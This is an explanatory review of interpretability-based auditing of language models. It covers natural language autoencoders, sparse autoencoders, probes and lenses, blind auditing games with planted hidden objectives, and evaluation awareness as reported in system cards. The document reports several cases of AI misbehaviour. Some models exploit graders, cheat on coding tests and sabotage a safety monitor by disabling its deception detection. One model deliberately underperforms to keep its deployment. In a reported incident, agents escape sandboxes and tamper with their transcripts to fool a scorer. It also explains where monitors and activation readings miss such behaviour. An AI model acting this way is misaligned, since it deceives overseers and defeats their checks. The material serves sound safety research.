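The researchers also edited descriptions to test whether they matched something the model used. For the couplet about the carrot and the "starving rabbit", the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to Opus 4.6's activation. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. A vector made from the word "mouse" might just promote that word, so a more convincing experiment used an edit that didn't name the desired output. The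 user asked for an odd number, but a system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions produced a vector that made odd answers much more common, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. The behaviour itself depended on small details of the prompt.

### False statements and omissions

NLA descriptions contain false statements about the text at what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call "a substantial rate", and training did not reduce it. The errors are usually about details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Statements about a text's general theme were right more often, as were statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Readers can catch these errors by checking the text, but they can't check claims about what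 the model was thinking this way, and there is no reason to assume that those claims are more accurate.

A model may be representing deception even if a description of its activations doesn't mention it. A description has fewer than 500 tokens, and the reconstruction leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained. Training rewards the verbaliser for mentioning a concept only if that improves the reconstruction, so it favours strong concepts over faint ones, as SAE training does.

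One case works as an accidental positive control, because the model stated the concept in its own words. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the situation looked like a test. The NLA's descriptions did not mention a test, even at tokens right next to those statements.

Sampling more descriptions helps if the omission is due to chance. If a description mentions a concept 10% of the time, at least one of 20 independent descriptions will mention it with probability $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. More samples don't help if the verbaliser can't put the concept into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which a model may be unable to describe even though other methods can detect it. The compute required also makes it impractical to describe every token in a transcript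 longer than about 10,000 tokens, so researchers have to choose where to look.

### When agreement counts as independent evidence

Dictionaries, probes, lenses and written explanations share some of their main limitations. After a search with one tool finds nothing, a second empty search with another adds little evidence that the concept is absent if it would miss the concept for the same reason.

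| Tool | Needs the concept in advance | Limited to linear directions | Limited to what the model can put into words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | no | mostly | no |
| linear probe | yes | yes | no |
| J-lens | no | yes | yes, in single tokens |
| NLA | no | no | probably |

Two empty searches with 40% misses and no false alarms lower a 50% probability that a concept is present to 14%, but only if their misses are independent. Suppose instead that 30% of concepts have a form that neither an SAE nor a linear probe can read, and that each tool misses one in seven of the rest independently. Each still misses 40% overall, but both miss a concept with probability

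$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{7}\right)^2 \approx 0.31$$

Two empty results then leave a 24% probability that the concept is present, not much lower than the 29% after one. More tools with the same blind spot could never bring the probability below 23%. All four tools in the table share at least one blind spot, since none can find a concept that the chosen prompts don't activate.

If the model might store a concept nonlinearly, an NLA is therefore a better second search than another linear tool. If the model might use a concept without being able to name it, a probe is better than a lens or an NLA, provided that someone has labelled examples. Researchers who have no examples and don't know what they are looking for can use an SAE, the only tool in the table that depends on neither labels nor the model's words. Many SAE features that the J-lens can't read concern syntax and similar bookkeeping,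 so the two tools cover different material.

Agreement that a concept is present has the same weakness if the tools share a source of false alarms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported the statements in NLA descriptions. But a story about fraud could activate a fraud feature, put "fraud" near the top of a lens reading and lead an NLA to mention it, all because fraud was the topic of the text, even if the model did not intend to deceive anyone. An intervention that changes the model's behaviour in the predicted way is better evidence, because a concept that is only the topic should not have that effect.

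## Blind searches for behaviours planted in a model

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a full-size model to have a hidden aim or secret, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. They have to work out what to look for, as they would in a real search, whereas in most comparisons between tools the researcher knows the concept in advance. The share of attempts that fail is a miss rate for the whole search, including the tool, the choice of prompts and the investigator's judgement. No other kind of test comes closer to measuring how often a real audit misses something.

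### A model that exploits its graders

In March 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published the best-known of these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that tries to get high scores from reward models, which automatically grade a chatbot's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, its makers first trained it on a text collection that included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, ranging from a harmless bias towards chocolate in recipes to a dangerous one against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to find the motive behind all the odd behaviours, not just notice one of them, such as adding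 chocolate to a recipe.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four human teams detected the hidden objective. With one miss in four, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 1% to 81%. The game therefore showed that such an audit can succeed, but gave almost no information about how often it would fail.

Human teams can play only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can play many times. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported results for an agent that could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to get stuck on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Repetition alone could explain this gain, since four independent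 attempts at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time. The agent may also win less often on a new model, because Anthropic used this game both to develop the agent and to test it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the documents about the Oxford paper. Real audits may not have an SAE trained on the model's own data. The successful SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for those documents. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools that enabled auditors to win earlier games worked by helping them trace the behaviour back to the training data. The SAE that failed had no clear feature for reward-model biases, even though the model had learned about them, much as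 the SAE trained on the Pile had no good feature for refusal.

Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model with attribution graphs. They found a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the network, and such features were often active on the token that introduces the assistant's reply. They found none in later layers, so a search confined to those layers would have missed the concept.

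### Searching with and without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in May 2026 to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Their auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original study. They trained both the NLA and an SAE on generic text, without the Oxford documents. The agent won if its report showed that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases in reward models.

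| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| none | won 12–15% of the time, against under 3% without an NLA | no reliable improvement |
| only the collection containing the Oxford documents | no improvement over searching alone | no reliable improvement |
| all of it | won more often | no reliable improvement |

Without training data, even an agent with an NLA missed the objective at least 85% of the time. If such audits never gave false alarms, one that found nothing would lower the probability that the objective is present from 50% to only about 46%.

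The SAE had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. In a typical successful run with an NLA, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations, some of which mentioned "known reward model biases". The NLA mainly helped the agent see what the odd behaviours had in common, and did not help it find significantly more of them.

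More data sometimes made the search worse. Agents that could search only the collection with the Oxford documents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. Agents with all the training data did less well because they assumed misbehaviour came from the later stages of training and mostly searched data from those stages.

The NLA's win rate is hard to generalise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed it just before the middle layer because Lindsey and colleagues had found the relevant feature there. When they trained NLAs two-thirds of the way through the network, the descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

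The NLA also started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented paper. An auditor could also start an NLA from a copy of a real model, but its descriptions might then draw on knowledge in its weights rather than on the activation it is supposed to describe. Mentions of the hidden aim also spiked halfway through the NLA's training, for reasons nobody understands, so the amount of training may affect whether a search succeeds.

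### Words on the Jacobian lens before the answer begins

*Verbalizable Representations* describes a different test on the same model. The researchers applied the Jacobian lens at the start of each reply and checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 words. Both words appeared consistently, even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word in the misbehaving model.

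They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its developers had trained it on documents describing particular ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on coding problems. One prompt asked for a function to check credit-card numbers, with no tests to cheat on. When the researchers forced the reply to begin with "I", the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", whereas for a normal model it showed "code" and "request". The same contrast appeared across 40 coding prompts. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed no sign of the cheating, so an auditor who tried only those would have found nothing.

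Neither test was blind, because the researchers knew what each model had learned and chose which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have seen "reward" and "bias" in a list with "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and could easily have overlooked them. The detection rate in a blind search could be much lower.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A single model can't show whether a tool works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of models. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it and on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

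The milder training against confession used only examples of evasive answers, while the stricter training also penalised the original confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that, before any training against confession, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on conversations on about 9%. After the stricter training, these rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

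The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times per condition and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| nothing | 35.5% |
| continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
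| writing the user's message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| forcing the reply's opening words, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| any one of these three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Plain questioning did well because behaviours such as flattery show up in ordinary replies. The three best tools sampled text in unusual ways without looking inside the model, and a helper model supplied up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

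SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any group of models. Among tools that used the model's activations, the best were activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) and a form of steering. Averaged over five such tools, including SAEs and the logit lens, the success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. It stayed at about 34% on models trained on conversations and given the milder training. On models given the stricter training, these tools lowered the success rate by 3.5–3.8 percentage points.

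The poor result for SAEs applies to one way of using them. The agent had an existing dictionary for the ordinary Llama model, but couldn't run it on its own prompts. It received only a filtered list of features from 50 generic prompts, which seriously limits the search when a behaviour has a narrow trigger. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everybody else. No tool that used activations helped the agent find this, probably in part because generic prompts don't trigger the behaviour. When the agent used prompts from the helper to have the target write users' messages, the target wrote as people who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

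SAEs did help with a model that was biased against regulating AI. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts with plain questioning, and in 8 when it had SAE features for AI governance and criticism of government systems to guide it. Other tools helped more, with the agent succeeding in 14 attempts with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the tools that used a helper model.

### Secrets that a model denies knowing

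Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested whether an auditor could recover a specific fact that a model was hiding. They trained one model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Another followed an encoded instruction that it would not reveal, and a third gave advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. The auditor, a small language model, guessed each secret from the trained model's answer and, in some conditions, the output of a tool.

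When the auditor asked for the secret directly, the best method was to force the reply to begin with words such as "My secret is:", which revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender with over 90% success. The logit lens and SAE features also improved on reading the answer alone, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret is active in only some runs. The tools did better on ordinary requests that required the secret knowledge. An auditor should therefore choose prompts that make the suspected knowledge useful, even if the model never states it.

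Almost nothing revealed the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly. Training had strongly suppressed that English word, and asking for it in another language worked noticeably better.

Lists of words from inside the models helped the auditor more than written descriptions of SAE features, which were broader and varied in quality. But this may be because the secrets were simple enough for a single word to reveal, such as a user's gender. A single word is less likely to reveal a more complex secret, such as a plan.

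Methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs don't always do so well. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game from 2025 in which these methods failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### When the investigator doesn't use the evidence

An audit can fail even when a tool reveals the right evidence. One AuditBench model writes code that passes tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE showed a directly relevant feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not check for hardcoded answers. Another model becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this, but the agents mistook it for excessive agreeableness.

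Agents also left tools unused. In two-thirds of the attempts where they could have the model continue raw text, they never did. Other tools distracted them from approaches that would have worked. For example, steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have, which the agents then investigated. This is one reason honesty steering did much worse than plain questioning.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Anthropic's pre-release audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations and wrote reports on the models. Bowman, who did not know which models were which, then had two hours to identify them and got all five right.

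The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost among thousands of other conversations, many with milder misbehaviour. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. In one, a model asked to repair a safety monitor had disabled the parts that detect deception.

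This case was easy in one respect because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. But the game also tested for false alarms, which AuditBench's success rates don't measure. Bowman put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

### Do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

The main objection to all these games is that a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training. There is good evidence that it can be easier. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that training on a narrow topic changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues had trained the secret-word model without any unrelated conversations. This biased its activations towards the secret and made tools that read them unrealistically effective. After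 they added ten times as much unrelated material to the training data, the same kinds of tools were largely ineffective when the auditor asked for the word directly.

Investigators in these games also know there is probably something to find, so they may search longer than an auditor of a real model would.

Other aspects of the games make the search harder. Researchers trained the AuditBench models not to confess, whereas a model that acquired a bad behaviour by accident might describe it when asked. The dictionary was also trained before the behaviours were planted, but a company auditing its own model could train one on the finished model.

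Sheshadri and colleagues respond to the objection by varying the training. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that were trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, and 22.2% of the time on models that were trained on conversations and given the stricter training. If a behaviour had a 50% chance of being present and an agent doesn't guess it, that chance falls to 33% at the higher success rate and 44% at the lower one, ignoring false alarms. Nobody knows which group a future model would resemble more, and the real figure could lie outside this range.

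The ranking of tools is no more reliable than the success rates. When the target continued raw text using the helper's prompts, the success rate was 86.6% on the easiest group. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain questioning by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of 12 did worse. A tool that has passed tests only on models trained with synthetic documents might therefore be no better than plain questioning in a real audit.

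The model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also developed broader misbehaviour that nobody had directly trained. But the Jacobian lens already showed words such as "fake" and "fraud" after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. Although the signal grew stronger later, it began with training that researchers had designed. The test therefore doesn't show whether the lens would detect a tendency that no training document had described.

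## Readings taken from deployed models

Anthropic also uses these tools on models it is about to release. Nobody has planted a behaviour in these models, so there is no known answer to check the readings against. Anthropic publishes some of the results in system cards, the documents that developers issue with new models to describe how they tested them. Many of the readings concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, its results are weak evidence about how it will behave in real use.

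Anthropic starts checking a model before its own staff can use it as an agent. Claude Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model when its *System Card* (2026) came out in April. According to the reference page *Claude Mythos Preview*, a team first ran about twelve quick assessments of the model in a 24-hour window. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the card, reports that researchers also used SAE features to monitor transcripts from post-training, the stage that turns a next-word predictor into an assistant.

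The readings sometimes reveal something that behaviour alone could not. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reports that Mythos 5 occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

### Unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used NLAs, which describe an activation in a short text. In one test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to retire it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

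Because nobody can directly check what the model believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their measure of awareness rose and fell when the model's belief should have. For each transcript, they generated one description for each of 50 random tokens from the model's responses. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found awareness of a test in any of the 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

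They first compared 16 evaluations with real use. The NLA flagged 2 of 50 internal Anthropic coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. The rate for the coding sessions was 4%, but with only 50 sessions the true rate could be as high as 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% doesn't clearly differ from real use.

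To steer the model, they then took its activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and subtracted its activations on a matching control prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this difference raised the NLA's measure and subtracting it lowered the measure.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

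Evaluations look like exams, so the NLA might describe an exam-like text even if the model has drawn no conclusion from it. That could explain the first and last results but not the steering result, because steering left the prompts unchanged. The steering result, however, shows that the NLA can detect a signal that researchers added, which may be clearer than the one the model produces by itself. Together, the three results are good evidence that the NLA detects unspoken awareness at least some of the time.

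These readings are not evidence of how often a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believes this 20% of the time, and that their rule of counting a response if any one of 50 sampled tokens shows awareness is arbitrary. On the blackmail test, the NLA descriptions showed awareness less often than the model's own written reasoning did. The researchers attribute this mainly to sampling. If 20 tokens in a response of 5,000 carry a sign of awareness, 50 random tokens will include at least one of them only about 18% of the time. Reading more tokens would not fully solve the problem, since the descriptions also missed awareness right next to the model's written statements of it.

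Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation would be simpler, but the question could prompt it to put together clues it had not connected at the time, and a deceptive model could lie.

### What changes when researchers suppress the awareness

A model may recognise a test without behaving differently, so researchers also suppress the recognition and observe what happens. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Tim Hua's Shortform* recounts that SAE features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, became active more often during post-training, and that the researchers then steered the model along these features.

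Anthropic repeated the experiment on Mythos Preview. When the researchers inhibited the representations associated with evaluation awareness, the model cooperated with misuse more often and became slightly more deceptive. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* describes the changes as consistent but not dramatic.

Suppressing a feature for AI safety could make a model behave worse for two reasons. The more obvious is that the model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. The feature might also support the model's caution in real use, in which case suppressing it would make the model less careful whether or not it had recognised a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker describes an experiment that avoids this ambiguity by editing the model's written reasoning. The model's covert behaviour increased after its remarks about being in a test were removed.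 This supports the first explanation, although the experiment used a different model.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* used linear probes to locate test awareness in several open-weight models and steered them towards or away from it. The steering significantly changed how safely the models behaved, but the effect differed between them. One reason may be that some models comply more readily with a harmful request if they think it has no real consequences.

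If suppressing awareness doesn't change a model's behaviour, the awareness may not matter, or the researchers may not have removed enough of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed how to check by reanalysing transcripts from nine evaluations in which the Opus 4.6 auditors had suppressed awareness to varying degrees. In three, both the NLA's measure and written awareness fell steadily as the suppression got stronger. In the other six, there was almost no measured awareness to begin with, so unchanged behaviour would be no evidence about whether awareness affects the model.

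### What a score of 1 means

The system card for Mythos Preview put a number on unspoken awareness. The model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of the card, gives a breakdown by turn of the conversation:

| What the researchers found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| no awareness | 83.0% |
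| unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
| awareness in the activations only | 6.5% |
| awareness in the text only | 0.8% |
| awareness in both | 0.3% |

The last two rows serve as an unplanned positive control. The model put its awareness into words in 1.1% of turns, and the activation readings detected it in only 0.3% of turns, or about 27% of those cases. That rate is rough, partly because some of the unclear turns may also have contained written awareness. If the readings detected unspoken awareness at the same rate and gave no false positives, the 6.5% would correspond to a true share of about 24%. "No awareness" in the top row therefore means only that the researchers detected none.

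Anthropic changed the scoring for its next generation of models, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which it released on November 9, 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. For the system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for several internal states. One of these was evaluation awareness, which the card defines as treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a substantive choice.

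| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | the state is "absent from the readouts" |
| 2–5 | the evidence is weak, or the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does |
| 6–10 | the readouts connect the state to a concrete choice or action |

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The other 57% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts include every one that scored 2–5, and some of those showed awareness of the test that didn't seem to affect the model's choices.

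A score of 1 describes only what the tools produced. Awareness in the model could be missed if the tools can't express it, if the investigator reads the wrong tokens or layers, or if the output is too vague for the judge to recognise. Suppose awareness of the test is present in 70 of 100 transcripts and the readings reveal it in 60% of those. Ignoring scores of 2–5, 42 transcripts get a high score and 58 get a 1, including 28 where awareness was present but missed. These numbers are made up, but they show that a result close to 43% is compatible with a much higher rate of awareness.

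The score also depends on the investigator's tools. The same activations might score 1 with the July version of the Jacobian lens and higher with the J++ lens from Ayonrinde and Lindsey.

High scores are uncertain for a different reason. A score of 6 implies that awareness affected the model's behaviour, but the judge infers this from readings, and only an intervention can test it. For example, a model might recognise that a fraud is staged but refuse to take part for unrelated reasons.

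cheema credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure awareness but makes two criticisms. One is that the card's wording is confusing and its results are incomplete, so readers can't tell how common awareness was. Publishing only the share of scores above 5 does hide how many transcripts scored 1. The other is that the card offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either size or direction. This is the more serious omission. If awareness makes the model behave better, the audit underestimates misbehaviour in real use. If it makes the model treat harmful requests as unreal and comply, the audit could overestimate it.

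Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, makes the broader complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic collects a lot of data but ultimately decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low.

### How developers word a result of "nothing found"

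A search that finds nothing can support a claim about the tool, the prompts searched, what the model represents, or how the model will behave. "Absent from the readouts" describes only the tool's output and needs no further assumptions, but other statements claim more than that.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. Deception appeared in the NLA descriptions at the token where the model gave its answer, but not before. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive the user.

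NLAs can miss awareness that a model states outright, so the lack of earlier references to deception is weak evidence by itself. But an attribution graph supported a different explanation for the answer. The model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and attended more strongly to that result than to the tool's. This makes the conclusion about planning more convincing, though it applies to only one prompt.

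Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 states that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". This is a claim about the model itself rather than about what Anthropic's search found. The word "new" also makes it a comparison with earlier models, including Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. In the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. If that uncertainty extends to Fable 5, the comparison is less reassuring than it seemed in July.

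The summary of the Mythos Preview card similarly moves from a measurement to a claim about conduct. Anthropic considered the rate of evaluation awareness low enough, together with other evidence, to believe it had "a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's edge-case behavior". If the readings miss most of the awareness, as they might given the 27% figure, the low rate provides little support for this belief, and the other evidence would have to justify it.

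Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes the largest claim, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Like the claim for Opus 5, it is about conduct, but it is explicitly a probability and rests on more than one search. Its four grounds are the company's alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and an analysis of how the company trained these particular models. The report lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". If so, the alignment assessment would be weakened more than the other three grounds, because a model that recognised the tests could have behaved well for that reason.

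METR, an independent evaluator, was more cautious when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR answered "Uncertain" when asked whether it agreed that the model could not hide misaligned goals. It was mainly concerned that tests that tempt a model to misbehave reveal less when the model can recognise them as artificial.

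The same post describes tests by Apollo Research on Meta's Muse Spark, which had the highest rate of written evaluation awareness that Apollo had seen. The model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It still took covert actions, and it deliberately underperformed to avoid losing its deployment. So an auditor can't assume that a model will always behave well when it recognises a test.

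### An incident that nobody looked inside

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and the message board the agents had used.

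The agents had researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found successful small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and said it could not rule out having missed better attempts. METR was careful with this partly negative result and did not conclude that the remaining 93% were genuine.

The investigation provided no evidence about the model's activations. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page report. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's researchers couldn't either. Neither report mentions a deception feature, but this doesn't count as a non-detection because, as far as the reports show, nobody searched for one.

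Better tools for reading activations might not have been necessary to stop the attack. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the system was not running. Henry supports such monitoring but argues that it has a weakness here, because it reads the same kind of text that the agents were trying to edit.

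Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team helped investigate recent cybersecurity incidents, including one during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator who knows what happened has an advantage over an auditor because the investigator already has the relevant prompts and tokens.

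### How much to rely on interpretability

Some researchers hope that studying a model's internals will eventually provide something close to a safety certificate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure directly. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan in which researchers would monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, and use that structure to improve a mathematical estimate of how the model behaves. Combining this estimate with a description of the inputs the model will receive would give a probability of failure, which further training could reduce.

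This approach would let researchers estimate the probability of a failure without seeing one. Testing alone would require about three million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in a million uses. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is hard if the model recognises tests. But Winer calls the approach a hoped-for pipeline, and its first requirement is a kind of estimator that works on a wide range of computations.

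Cammarata is optimistic for a different reason, arguing that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. That would still not certify that a model has no harmful mechanism, because one could depend on the remaining neurons or on how the understood ones combine.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in his 2025 essay on deceptive AI that interpretability will not reliably find deception but is worth having as one layer of defence among several. A layer can be useful even if it misses a lot. If behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and readings of activations miss 60%, using both would miss 12%, provided that their misses are independent. They might complement each other well in detecting evaluation awareness, since the activations of a model that behaves perfectly in a test may still reveal that it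 has recognised the test.

Google DeepMind's team announced a change of direction in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that the team had moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. It chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller problems whose results researchers can check. The team also gave a practical reason, quoted by Henry, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet as an influential example. Anthropic addressed an immediate question about the model's test results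 without fully explaining how the model works.

Proxy tasks with known answers can also serve as positive controls, but only for audits that resemble those tasks. The team's earlier comparison of SAEs with probes served as one.

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's team described a similar shift. Its main aim had been to fully understand how neural networks work by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that isn't stated in a model's output and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

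Lindsey gives two main reasons for the urgency. First, models have already misbehaved seriously, including by attacking real systems and trying to cover up disallowed actions, so developers need to find out why. Second, models' written reasoning may become less informative. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

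These are strong reasons for developers to want readings of activations, but they don't make the readings more accurate, and they make misses harder to discover. The turns in which Mythos Preview wrote that it was in a test showed how often the activation readings had failed to detect this. If models stop writing such remarks, auditors will lose that check and need other positive controls.
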